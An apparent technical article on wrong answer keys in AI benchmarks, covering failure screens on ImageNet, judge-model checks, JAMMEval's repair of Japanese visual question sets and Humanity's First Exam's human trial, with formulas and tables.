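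Volkov and colleagues released the second set, ReImageNet, in August 2026. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every object that stands out at first viewing and belongs to one of the 1,000 classes. They worked through related classes together and wrote a definition of each class before labelling its images. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images need several labels, and 3.8% of the images show nothing from any ImageNet class. The 12% includes the 3.8%, so in the other 8% or so the annotators found ImageNet objects but not the one the label names. For example, an image labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks nearly the same to a layperson. The annotators identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

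The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images, according to Guo, excluding the 2% on which the ReImageNet annotators were unsure. Because most labels are right by either standard, two teams that rejected the same numbers of labels at random would still agree on about 77%. Of the 9,858 original labels rejected in at least one relabelling, only 3,008 (31%) were rejected in both. ReaL rejects more, mainly because its crowd workers accepted none of the candidate labels for 6% of the images. The figures below are based on ReImageNet unless labelled ReaL.

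ReImageNet also has errors. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, covers a partial version with 625 classes. Annotators rechecked images where GPT-4o disagreed with their labels, and in about half of the single-label cases they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. Volkov and colleagues have since begun a second pass over the full set, with model predictions visible.

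### What survives when every classifier fails

Guo ran failure screens on these images with 103 public classifiers. The main group is 66 classifiers that were trained on ImageNet's own training labels. A screen keeps an image if every model in it predicts something other than the original label.

All 66 classifiers fail on 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the set. ReImageNet gives a clear judgement on the labels of 1,833 of these, and 61% are wrong, compared with 11.1% for all images. Under ReaL the share is 69%. Another 26% of the 1,833 have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a model may have named one of the others. Only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object that no model can name, which is the kind of image wanted for a hard benchmark.

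A short formula connects these numbers. Let

- π be the share of all images that have a wrong label
- f be the share of all images that survive the screen
- c be the share of wrongly labelled images that survive
- θ be the share of survivors that have a wrong label

Among N images, πN have a wrong label and cπN of those survive. The survivors number fN in total, so

θ = cπN / fN = πc / f

Of the 48,912 images, 5,410 have a wrong label, so π is 0.111. With the 66 classifiers, 1,833 images survive the screen, so f is 0.0375. About 1,118 of the survivors have a wrong label, so c is 1,118/5,410 = 0.207. Wrongly labelled images therefore make up 0.111 × 0.207/0.0375, or 61%, of the survivors. The screen concentrates errors because about 21% of wrongly labelled images survive it, compared with 1.6% of correctly labelled ones.

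### Predicting the error rate of a new screen

Stricter screens leave a larger share of errors, and Guo found that the increase follows a fairly regular curve. Each time the number of survivors halves, the error rate among them rises by a factor of 1.34 if the halving comes from adding models, and by 1.49 if it comes from showing one model more random crops of each image. For screens that require several models to fail, the fitted curve is approximately

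c = 1.48 × f^0.58

ImageNet-D, a benchmark of computer-generated pictures, kept images that four models got wrong. Guo applied the same rule to ImageNet's photographs and kept 10.8% of them. The curve then gives c = 0.41 and θ = 0.111 × 0.41/0.108, or about 42%, compared with a measured rate of 41.4%.

Guo fitted the curve on the 66 classifiers and then tested it on other models, other published rules and other images:

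| Screen | Images that survive | Predicted share of wrong labels | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule: four models fail | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule: one model fails on 324 crops | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule: one model, limited to 200 classes, fails on ten crops | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| New images (ImageNet-V2): all 66 classifiers fail | 7.3% | 45.7% | 66.7% |

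The curve also did well on almost 400 screens built from two other families of models, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points for each family. These tests used the same photographs, so they show that the curve works for new models but not whether it works for new images.

The prediction for ImageNet-A's rule was far too high because the model could choose among only 200 classes. With fewer wrong classes to choose from, a model fails on fewer images, which makes the screen look strict. But the restriction removes correctly and wrongly labelled images from the failures about equally, so the share of wrong labels among them barely changes. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, 6.9% of the images survived the screen and 28% of those had wrong labels, within four points of the prediction.

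On new images the curve tended to predict too few errors. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, and about 50 people have voted on the label of each test picture. The official label differs from the most common vote for only 0.8% of the test pictures. Guo's strictest screens left between 13 and 36 pictures, and about half of those had wrong labels. The curve's predictions were off by 10.1 points on average, probably because good classifiers seldom fail on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, so their few recorded failures are largely label errors. Within ImageNet, wrong labels also make up a larger share of the recorded mistakes of better classifiers, from 18% for AlexNet, the weakest of the 66, to 42% for the most accurate.

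The result is less clear for ImageNet-V2, which repeats ImageNet's collection procedure with 10,000 new photographs. The 66.7% comes from a human relabelling. When two judge models supplied the verdicts instead, the estimate was 53%, and the curve's prediction of 58% was slightly too high. Whether the curve predicts too high or too low therefore depends on whether humans or models judge the labels.

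Guo also tested the curve on VQA v2, using disputed answers (those that fewer than half of the ten annotators gave) in place of wrong labels. Six VLMs answered 50,000 questions, of which 19% had a disputed answer. The median share was 44% among questions that one model failed, 59% among those that three failed, and 66% among those that all six failed. The curve was off by 1.6 points on average, although Guo had fitted it to photographs with class names. Guo counted any answer other than the official one as a failure, which penalizes a model for giving an answer that only a minority of annotators gave. But when Guo also accepted answers that at least three annotators had given, the disputed share among questions that all six models failed rose to 77%.

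### Benchmarks built from failures

To build a benchmark, *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) ran CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 324 crops of each picture in several ImageNet-style collections. The candidates for the benchmark were the 13,925 pictures that CLIP got wrong in every crop.

The builders expected some labels to be wrong and tried to remove them. They first discarded 295 unusable images, including an entirely black picture labelled "great white shark". One researcher then checked the remaining 13,630 and flagged 3,133 as doubtful. After groups of students reviewed those, the builders dropped 2,280. They also removed 370 images because their classes overlap, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". They estimated that 14.7% of the labels in the final set of 10,980 were still noisy.

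The true share is probably at least twice that. Guo traced 5,646 of the pictures back to ImageNet's validation set and looked them up in ReImageNet. Of those with a firm verdict, 32% show none of the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts. For the half of the benchmark that comes from elsewhere, one volunteer labelled 200 pictures without seeing any model's output. The volunteer could decide 143 of them, and 41% of those had a wrong label. The cleaning depended heavily on its first step, because the students did not review the about 10,500 pictures that the first reader did not flag.

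ImageNet-A's labels were much better. Its builders collected web photographs that a classifier got wrong, then had people select those with one clear object. The same volunteer could decide on 140 pictures and found wrong labels in 10% of them (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), which is no worse than ImageNet as a whole. The volunteer could not decide on the other 60, though, so the share among all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. The human selection probably removed many errors, but there were fewer to remove, since only about 24% of labels are wrong when the 200-class rule is applied to ImageNet.

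Volkov and colleagues judge ImageNet-A more harshly. They report that errors are 1.7 to 5.8 times as common in six benchmarks derived from ImageNet as in ImageNet itself, with ImageNet-A the worst. They looked only at images on which two strong models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. For ImageNet images in the classes that ImageNet-A uses, this shared answer contradicted the new labels 2.6% of the time. For ImageNet-A images, it contradicted the benchmark's own labels 14.8% of the time, 5.8 times as often.

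The 2.6% measures how often both models are wrong, because the labels have already been corrected, while the 14.8% also includes errors in the benchmark's labels, so their ratio doesn't compare two rates of label error. Volkov and colleagues subtract one from the other and conclude that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 labels, or 5.8%, are wrong. This estimate assumes that the models are as reliable on ImageNet-A as on ordinary photographs, which is doubtful because its pictures were chosen for fooling classifiers. The volunteer's 10% is consistent with this lower bound and is about one and a half times ImageNet's 6.5% error rate for the same 200 classes.

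### How many errors a unanimous screen misses

A builder who wants to clean a benchmark can use the same screen in reverse, by inspecting the survivors and removing the bad ones. The quantity c is then the screen's recall. These figures follow from Guo's counts:

| Images that the screen flags | Share of all images | Precision (θ) | Recall (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ResNet-50, is wrong | 24% | 28% | 59% |
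| At least 40 of 66 models are wrong | 15% | 38% | 50% |
| At least 50 of 66 models are wrong | 11% | 42% | 44% |
| All 66 models are wrong | 4% | 61% | 21% |

The unanimous screen has the best precision but misses about 79% of the wrong labels, or about 83% under ReaL. A single mediocre classifier finds nearly three times as many errors but flags six times as many images to check.

With 1,000 classes, a model would hardly ever match a wrong label by chance. Classifiers match wrong labels partly because they have learned patterns in how ImageNet images are labeled. Beyer and colleagues give the example of "desktop computer", a class whose photographs usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that named one of the visible objects at random would match the original label 30% of the time, but two leading classifiers matched it 71% of the time, evidently because they had learned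 which object is usually labeled.

Something similar seems to happen with labels that are plainly wrong. In ReImageNet, 2,763 images need only one label and were originally given the wrong one. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, gives the correct class for 36% of these images and GPT-5.4 for 46%, although EVA-02 is about 14 points more accurate over the whole set.

The real recall may be even lower. Annotators in both relabellings saw suggestions from models, and Beyer and colleagues never checked labels that all six of their models supported. The count of wrong labels therefore excludes any error that both models and people missed, and a failure screen would miss it too.

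The first stage of *DatBench* is the same kind of screen, since it flags only questions that all 27 models fail. If it missed the same share of errors as the ImageNet screen, about four in five wrong keys would have passed without inspection. This figure is inferred from the ImageNet result, and the true share may be lower, because most VLMs have not trained on a benchmark's answer keys and so should be less likely to repeat its errors. The VQA v2 screen also caught a larger share than the ImageNet screen. With θ = 66%, f = 13.4% and π = 19%, the formula gives c = 0.46, so the questions that all six VLMs failed include almost half of the disputed answers. But that screen used only six models, and each additional model makes it more likely that at least one will match a wrong key and keep the question from being flagged.

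Wrong answer keys should be especially hard to catch on yes-or-no questions. A classifier that misreads a wrongly labelled photograph will usually pick some third class, which still counts as a failure. On a yes-or-no question, a model that misreads the picture matches the wrong key. The screen therefore flags a wrongly keyed question only if every model answers it correctly, and one weak model is enough to hide the error. If 27 models each have an independent 95% chance of answering correctly, they all do so on 25% of such questions. At 90%, the share falls to 6%. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so unanimous success is more common than these figures suggest.

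POPE gives some support for this. Mohammad and Younis checked the questions that almost every model failed and found 296 errors, only about 39% of the total they estimate. VQA v2 provides no evidence on this point, because a yes-or-no answer almost never counts as disputed.

Unanimous disagreement with a key also doesn't prove that the key is wrong, because models can share a gap in knowledge. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) makes this point about written science questions. Of three suspicious questions checked by hand, one had independent evidence of a wrong key, one was ambiguous, and one listed the same wrong option twice.

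### Judge models against human labels

Guo used two judge models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each saw the image and a short list of classes with dictionary definitions, including the official label and up to four alternatives from classifiers. It then decided whether the official label was correct. An image counted as mislabelled only if both judges rejected the label. ReImageNet supplied the truth for the first three rows below, and the volunteer's labels for the last two:

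| Images | Share with a wrong label | Joint precision | Joint recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, random | 11% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet, selected by failure screens | 50% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-Hard, from ImageNet | 32% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-Hard, from other sources | 41% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The judges wrongly rejected about 27 of 243 correct labels (11%) on the screened images and 7 of 260 (3%) on the random ones. Their precision is higher on the screened images only because half of those labels are wrong, so most rejections are right. A benchmark builder who measures a judge's precision on screened images should therefore expect lower precision on the rest of the benchmark.

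Recall varies even more. On ImageNet-A the judges found one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer had identified. The sample is small and one volunteer can err. But in a control test the volunteer rejected no correct labels and missed 4 of 14 wrong ones, so the 14 labels identified on ImageNet-A are probably real errors. Before relying on the judges, Guo had required them to reach a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.50 on screened ImageNet images. They passed easily, but that result did little to predict their performance on ImageNet-A.

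The ReaL labels, which come from an earlier human relabelling, are also imperfect. Measured against ReImageNet on the same screened images, they have a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.81. The judges raised fewer false alarms than ReaL but missed more errors.

The recall of a two-stage filter is the screen's recall multiplied by the judge's. With ImageNet's figures, a unanimous screen followed by these judges would remove 0.21 × 0.68 = 14% of the wrong labels. A perfect judge would raise this only to 21%. DatologyAI instructed its judge to reject keys when in doubt, which probably increases recall and lowers precision, but no instruction can make the judge catch errors that the screen misses.

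In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether judge models notice mistakes in answers about images. They took good answers to 600 prompts, had a model insert small mistakes such as a wrong colour or an object that isn't there, and had people confirm that each change deserved a lower grade. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 then graded the answers. When they graded one answer at a time, 25% to 48% of the mistakes left the grade unchanged, depending on the model and the instructions. When they compared the original and altered answers side by side, they failed to prefer the original in 12% to 23% of cases. When they had a correct reference answer, they gave the altered answer full marks in 15% to 22% of cases.

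Khan and colleagues also included harmless changes, such as paraphrases, which the judges should have called ties. In side-by-side comparisons, the judges preferred the original alone in roughly 77% to 88% of those cases, almost exactly as often as when the change was a real mistake. This makes the side-by-side result less reassuring, because the judges apparently detected changes without distinguishing mistakes from harmless edits. When the judges graded one answer at a time, harmless changes also moved the grade nearly as often as real mistakes did.

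Checking an answer key is most like grading a single answer, because the judge sees one image, one question and one proposed answer. But the planted mistakes were deliberately subtle and many of the answers were longer than a typical key, so the miss rates are not reliable estimates of how often a judge would miss a wrong key.

### Scores on corrected labels

Guo rescored the classifiers on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard in two ways. Lenient scoring accepts the original answers and every other class that the ReImageNet annotators found in the picture. This raises the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. But lenient scoring can only raise scores, because a model that repeats a wrong label still gets credit.

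Strict scoring accepts only classes that are in the picture and leaves out images with no ImageNet class. On the remaining 4,767 images, the same model's score rises from 64.3% to 65.3%, a gain small enough to be chance. The old score was nearly correct only because two large errors happened to almost cancel. Under strict scoring, the model gains credit for 26% of the answers that the old labels had marked wrong, which adds about 9 points, and loses credit for 13% of those they had marked right, which subtracts about 8.

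Rankings changed little. Under strict scoring, no top-ten model moved more than two places, and about 96% of pairs among the 103 models kept their order. Most of these classifiers trained on the same ImageNet labels, so they probably gained and lost on mostly the same images. Models with different training can fare differently. Volkov and colleagues found that the new labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on ImageNet from 72.5% to 77.6% while EVA-02 stayed at about 91%, which narrowed the gap from 19 points to 14. Part of GPT-5.4's gain, however, comes from accepting several labels per image.

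Corrections can also reverse a conclusion without changing the top of the ranking much. Under ImageNet-Hard's original answers, 22 models that match images with text scored 3.7 points lower than expected from their ordinary ImageNet scores, but under the corrected answers they scored 2.1 points higher than expected. The reversal depends on judge models' corrections to the half of the benchmark that does not come from ImageNet. On the ImageNet half, where people made the corrections, the shortfall only shrank from 12.5 points to 8.4.

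Guo also tried keeping only images that passed the failure screen and whose labels people had verified. The screen kept 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and both relabelings confirmed 444 of these as correctly labelled pictures of a single object. The 36 classifiers not used in the screen averaged 22% accuracy on the full 5,735, and wrong labels accounted for 48% of their errors. They averaged 44% on the verified 444, compared with 79% on ImageNet as a whole. The verified images are therefore still hard, but benchmark builders who want such a set need many candidates, since both relabelings confirmed fewer than one in twelve of the screened images.

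## JAMMEval: repairing questions instead of removing them

Keeping only one candidate in twelve requires a large pool, and Japanese has far fewer questions about images than English. Sugiura and colleagues built JAMMEval from seven Japanese benchmarks with 1,925 questions in total, presenting a first version in March 2026 and the full collection in April. Two of the benchmarks had no more than 55 questions each. Deleting every faulty question could have left too few to compare models, so the team rewrote faulty questions where they could.

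| Benchmark | Subject | Questions before | Questions after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JDocQA | documents from public bodies | 1,164 | 861 | 26.0% |
| CVQA, Japanese part | culture, multiple choice | 203 | 200 | 1.5% |
| JGraphQA | charts and tables for investors | 200 | 196 | 2.0% |
| CC-OCR-JA | text in images | 150 | 145 | 3.3% |
| Heron-Bench | Japanese films, buildings and the like | 103 | 88 | 14.6% |
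| JA-Multi-Image-VQA | several images at once | 55 | 53 | 3.6% |
| JA-VLM-Bench | Japanese objects and culture | 50 | 49 | 2.0% |
| Total | | 1,925 | 1,592 | 17.3% |

JDocQA accounts for 303 of the 333 removals. In the March version, questions were usually removed because their image duplicated another or held too little information to ask about. The discard rates are poor estimates of noise because many faulty questions were rewritten and kept.

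### Two rounds and six outcomes

The researchers did the first round of annotation themselves. Their tool displayed each image with its original question and answer, and the annotator either typed a new pair or skipped the item. Every question had to have exactly one answer, and nobody should be able to guess it from the question alone. New questions also had to be hard for VLMs. Outside annotators then did a second round, after which the collection had 1,592 questions. The March version, which only the researchers had annotated, had 1,595 from the same seven benchmarks.

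Each question ended up with one of six outcomes:

- unchanged
- minor edit, which tidies the wording but keeps the meaning
- disambiguation, which narrows the question until only one answer fits
- answer correction, which changes a wrong key
- replacement, which puts a new question to the same image
- removal

A small edit was enough to repair one Heron-Bench question about an illustration. The original question stated that a famous film director had made the work and asked whose it might be, and its key was several sentences about style and attention to detail. The new question asks which director's work the illustration comes from, and the key is "Hayao Miyazaki". Other questions had no single correct answer. One in CVQA is about what a parent typically replies when a child asks "Is there someone inside?", presumably about a costumed mascot. The options include "Yes, you know a lot" and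 "Hmm, I wonder", and the right choice depends on the parent.

The longest worked example comes from JDocQA. A visitor who has just watched trained cormorants catch river fish at Oze asks whether cormorant fishing takes place all year and how to join in. According to the original answer key, it is a summer tradition, and applicants should contact the boat office. The key also includes that the fee depends on whether they charter or share a boat, and that packages are available. A model that replied "Only in summer, and you should contact the boat office" would have answered both parts of the question, but a grader comparing the reply with the key might mark it wrong for omitting the fees.

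The rewritten question asks for the date the cormorant fishing season opens, and the answer key is 11 May, which any grader can check. The new question also requires less of the model, which no longer has to collect several facts from a document and decide which of them the visitor needs.

### Why verified sets needed less repair

In the March version, Sugiura and colleagues left 96.1% of the CVQA questions unchanged and found very few faults in JGraphQA. They note that the builders of both datasets had included a verification stage. They apparently changed at least the wording of every question they kept in Heron-Bench and JDocQA. A language model had written Heron-Bench's original answers.

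Verification plausibly helps because a second reader doesn't know which answer the writer had in mind, and so notices when two answers fit. Question format probably matters too. CVQA supplies answer options and JGraphQA asks about charts and tables, while one Heron-Bench question asks for a detailed description of an illustration. Seven benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of verification from that of format. JGraphQA also distributes links to PDF files instead of images, and some of the files seem to have changed since its release, so the four questions removed from it may not reflect careless annotation.

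A verified question can still be answerable without its image. In March, GPT-4o got about 45% of the CVQA questions right without seeing the images, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With the images, InternVL3.5-8B scores only 50.5% on the same benchmark, according to LLM-jp, a Japanese language-model project that shares members with the JAMMEval team. Correcting the answer key does not fix this problem, because the clues are in the wording and the options.

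### Scores before and after

JAMMEval tests the same models on the old and new versions of each benchmark. Mean accuracy rose from 46.9% to 62.2% on Heron-Bench, from 42.5% to 68.8% on JDocQA, and by 43.4 percentage points on CC-OCR-JA. Each model's score also generally varied less between repeated runs on the same questions, as measured by the standard deviation.

The gap between the best and worst model widened on most benchmarks, from 43.0 to 48.9 points on Heron-Bench and from 26.0 to 44.6 on CC-OCR-JA. The Heron-Bench change could easily be due to chance. A score of 62% on 88 questions has a standard error of about five points. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the questions share only 21 images, so a model that misreads one image may get several questions wrong.

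A training experiment from March gives better evidence that the new JDocQA is more sensitive. Sugiura and colleagues trained a VLM for 60,000 steps on three data mixtures and tested it along the way with both versions of the benchmark. Scores on the repaired version changed more clearly with further training and with the choice of data. They suggest that scores on ambiguous questions in the original barely changed as the model improved, so a minority of the questions determined the changes in the overall score. The added sensitivity helps developers choose between training mixtures, whether it comes from corrected faults or from a different kind of question.

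### Were the rankings preserved?

The JAMMEval team concludes that repair largely preserved the order of the models, since the rank correlation between old and new scores is close to 1 for most of the benchmarks. For JDocQA it is 0.77, however, and for CC-OCR-JA 0.78. The measure is Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the number of places by which each model moved. The March tests covered 11 models. With that number, a correlation of 0.77 means that the squared moves add up to about 50. Two models five places apart could have swapped while the other nine stayed put, or many models could have moved by about two places each.

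Those changes are substantial when choosing between models, and they affect most of the collection, since JDocQA and CC-OCR-JA together supply 1,006 of the 1,592 questions (63%). Chance may explain some of the change on CC-OCR-JA, where the standard error is about four points because there are only 145 questions. Chance is a weaker explanation for JDocQA, where the standard error is about one and a half points, unless several models were nearly tied.

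The high correlations elsewhere also offer limited reassurance, because the models tested in March ranged from 2 billion parameters to Gemini 3 Pro, and almost any reasonable test would put most of them in roughly the same order. Small benchmarks can't show whether repair preserves the order of models of similar strength, which is harder to establish.

### Repair or a new task

The gain of 43.4 points on CC-OCR-JA is weak evidence of faulty keys because the task also changed. The original task was to transcribe all the text in an image in reading order. JAMMEval kept the images but replaced this task with new questions, each about a particular piece of text. Suppose a model reads each word correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It would transcribe 100 words without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), but would get a three-word answer right 97% of the time. A strict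 grader would therefore record a large gain even if every original key had been correct.

Deletion cannot explain the whole gain on JDocQA or Heron-Bench. On JDocQA, an accuracy of 42.5% on 1,164 questions is about 495 correct answers. Even if all 303 deleted questions had been answered incorrectly, deleting them would have raised accuracy only to 57.5% (495 of 861). At least 11.3 points of the rise to 68.8% must therefore come from changes to the questions and answer keys. On Heron-Bench, deletion could have raised the score to 54.9% at most, which leaves at least 7.3 points of the gain to such changes.

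Some of that remainder may come from easier questions. The researchers required new questions to be hard for VLMs, but a replacement could still be easier than the original, as it probably is in the cormorant example. They also replaced JDocQA questions that required several images with new ones about the first image alone.

To measure the effect of corrected answer keys alone, the researchers could take only the questions whose outcome was "answer correction", where the image and question did not change. They would grade each model's saved answers with the old key and again with the new one, so any difference in score would come from the key. They should first shorten the old key to match the style of the new one, or the comparison would also measure how well the judge handles long keys. If 10% of a benchmark's questions had corrected keys and accuracy on those rose from 20% to 70%, the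 corrections would account for five points of the overall gain.

A similar breakdown could show whether the replacement questions are easier than the sound original ones. They probably are if models score much higher on them than on questions that needed only a minor edit.

### Errors that come from the judge

Many of the errors that repair removed from Heron-Bench came from the judge model rather than the models being tested. On the original version, the judge caused most of the errors recorded for Gemini 3 Pro, largely because the questions were ambiguous. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate fell after repair, and it now scores close to the maximum on most of the collection. The judge still causes a significant part of the remaining errors.

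Like the judge that Ye and colleagues used for short answers, this one works without the image and has to treat the answer key as correct. Its instructions are to accept alternative names, extra context and more specific answers, so it is less likely to reject a correct answer because of its wording.

Even after a benchmark is repaired, the choice of judge can change which model ranks first. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised the 4,428 written olympiad mathematics problems in Omni-MATH without deleting any. They edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for automatic grading, for instance because they asked for a proof or relied on a missing picture. Two judge models, GPT-5 mini and the benchmark's original judge, then graded five systems on the 4,181 untagged problems. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first under GPT-5 mini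 but not under the original judge.

The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and mathematicians reviewed 100 of these cases. Fourteen exposed faults in the problems or keys that the repair had missed. In one, the key listed four pairs of numbers as the full solution, although others, such as 9 and 2, also satisfy the condition. GPT-5 gave a complete answer, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it had been instructed to trust the key. Bad keys should be more common among disputed answers, so the fourteen cases do not imply that 14% of all the problems are faulty. Excluding these cases, the original judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements. GPT-5's total score hardly depended on the judge, so the original judge's mistakes must have mostly cancelled out.

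### When a benchmark is too small to cut

DatologyAI loses little by removing questions where it has hundreds of thousands to choose from, but even modest cuts can make a small benchmark unusable. LLM-jp excludes any benchmark with fewer than 100 questions from its averages. Heron-Bench fell below that threshold when repair reduced it from 103 questions to 88. The two smallest sets were already below it before repair.

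On benchmarks this small, a few questions can change a score substantially. LLM-jp reports that the trial version of its 9-billion-parameter VLM scored 88.7% on JA-Multi-Image-VQA and the finished version scored 75.5%, a 13-point difference that comes from seven questions. Repairing questions keeps a benchmark from shrinking further, but only adding new ones would make it precise enough to compare similar models.

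Later scores suggest that the repair went well. LLM-jp lists Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, at 98.8% on the repaired JGraphQA and 93.3% on the repaired JDocQA. The model could seldom match a wrong answer key on a short-answer question unless it had learned that key in training. The share of wrong keys is therefore unlikely to be much above 1% in JGraphQA or 7% in JDocQA, and is probably lower, since some of the misses must be real mistakes. JGraphQA also has almost no room left to show differences between strong models, because a small model already scores close to 100%.

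Repair is hard to use more widely mainly because it requires expertise. The JAMMEval team could check about 2,000 questions by hand because most of them need little more than careful reading and some knowledge of Japan. DatologyAI's judge removed 420 questions from MMMU-Pro, fewer than the JAMMEval team rewrote in JDocQA alone, but repairing them would take specialists in many university subjects. When specialists are unavailable, tagging doubtful questions, as Ballon and colleagues did, keeps them out of the score but preserves them for someone with the right knowledge to repair later.

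## Humanity's First Exam: testing questions on people before release

The JAMMEval team repaired questions that were already in public use. Benchmark builders can also look for faults earlier, by having people answer the questions before any scores appear. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google did this for a benchmark of simple tasks released on 24 November 2026. It has 544 prompts, 316 of them with an image. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark is meant to test whether models get such tasks right every time.

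### Easy for people, but missed by a model

Kelly and colleagues wrote new "seed" prompts that seemed solvable with common sense or a careful look. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Otherwise many prompts would have been too easy to show differences between current models.

This second condition is a mild failure screen, so it tends to select prompts with wrong keys, as the screens in Guo's ImageNet tests did. Suppose 5% of draft prompts have a wrong key and always count as failures. If models answer sound prompts correctly 97% of the time, independently on each try, they will fail at least once in 20 tries on 46% of sound prompts (1 − 0.97²⁰). Prompts with wrong keys then make up about 10% of accepted prompts, twice their share of the drafts. If models are right 99% of the time, that share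 rises to 22%, so the problem gets worse as models improve.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test whose developers also rejected questions that models could answer. The research organisation FutureHouse judged about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, which helped build the exam, later found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a similar subset. Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. Google's builders relied on a human trial and a separate audit.

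### From 315 families to 136

Kelly and colleagues expanded each seed into a family of five prompts by writing four variants with different names, wording or pictures. In one family, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter of each word in a picture, and a variant asks about the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Every variant also had to defeat at least one model, from a panel that now numbered seven. This produced 315 complete families, which then went through three steps:

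| Step | Families left | Prompts left |
|---|---|---|
| Complete families | 315 | 1,575 |
| At least three of four people solve the seed | 251 | 1,255 |
| Audit of seeds, variants and grading | 136 | 680 |
| Drop one variant from each family | 136 | 544 |

In the human trial, four people answered each seed using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They could not use calculators, web search or AI.

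The audit removed a whole family if its seed or at least two of its variants were ambiguous, had a wrong answer key, caused problems for the automatic grader or changed the task. It eliminated 115 (46%) of the 251 families whose seeds people had already solved. In the last step, the builders dropped any variant the audit had flagged. If none was flagged, they dropped the redundant variant that models passed most often, which again favoured prompts that models fail.

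The 46% is the share of families rejected, so it can't be read as a noise rate for prompts. It includes grading problems and unfaithful variants, where the answer keys may be correct, and Kelly and colleagues do not break it down by cause. If only the seed was at fault in each rejected family, the audit found 115 bad prompts out of 1,255, or 9%. If all five prompts were at fault, and every surviving family also had one bad variant, it found 711, or 57%.

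### What the human trial could not check

The four people saw only the seed prompts, so the 408 variants among the 544 final prompts were never tested on people. Each variant has its own answer key and often its own picture, and either can be wrong even if the seed has no errors. Gemini generated most of the pictures, and image generators can easily add a stray object or distort a letter.

A seed with a wrong key can also pass a trial if the people answering it make the same mistake as its author. Three of the four people who answered a question about an event that never happened named a real treaty. The seed would have passed if its author had made that mistake too.

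The trial seems to have exposed few faults. A reviewer compared all the human answers with the keys and attributed 244 of the 248 mismatches to human error rather than a faulty prompt, so the comparison revealed faults in at most four seeds. The 64 seeds that failed the trial account for 156 of the mismatches, so most of those seeds were probably sound but harder than their authors had expected. The audit found most of the faulty prompts.

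The variants that survived the audit appear to be about as sound as the seeds. Among the 12 best models, the share of prompts answered correctly on all four tries differs by at most 4.5 percentage points between seeds and variants. The seed is the most-failed prompt in about a quarter of the families with failures, as expected by chance. If the untested variants had many more wrong answer keys than the seeds, models would fail them clearly more often.

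A few individual variants are still worth rechecking. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 tries. The other three prompts had 11 failures combined. That variant had passed the audit and may just have a harder picture, but a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern.

### People at 91%, models at 98%

Of people's answers to the 315 original seeds, 80.3% were correct, compared with 90.8% (494 of 544) for the 136 seeds in the final benchmark. The whole increase came from dropping seeds that fewer than three people had solved. Accuracy was already 90.8% on the 251 seeds left after that step, and the audit did not change it.

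New people would probably score lower, because some seeds passed the trial by luck. All four people solved 159 of the 251 seeds, and three solved the other 92. If Google had asked only three of the four, chosen at random, and kept the seeds that all three solved, the fourth person would have solved 159/(159 + 92/4) = 87% of them. Google's actual rule was looser, so a fifth person should do slightly worse.

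The five best models answer 96% to 98% of all prompts correctly on a single try, compared with 91% for one unaided person. The reviewer attributed all 50 remaining human misses to human error, whereas on many benchmarks a human score of 91% would raise the suspicion that up to 9% of the answer keys are faulty and that models scoring higher have learned the annotators' habits. The reviewer's finding is partly a result of the audit, which had already removed seeds with known faults, but the models' scores support it. If faulty keys had caused the human misses, models should also do worse on the seeds that one person missed, but the 18 models averaged 93% on those seeds and 89% on the seeds that everyone solved.

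People and models also find different subjects difficult. On the original seeds, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate in mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%), where they made mistakes such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. On the final seeds, models scored 98% in mathematics and 83% on vision. A higher overall score for the models therefore does not mean that they are better than people at vision questions.

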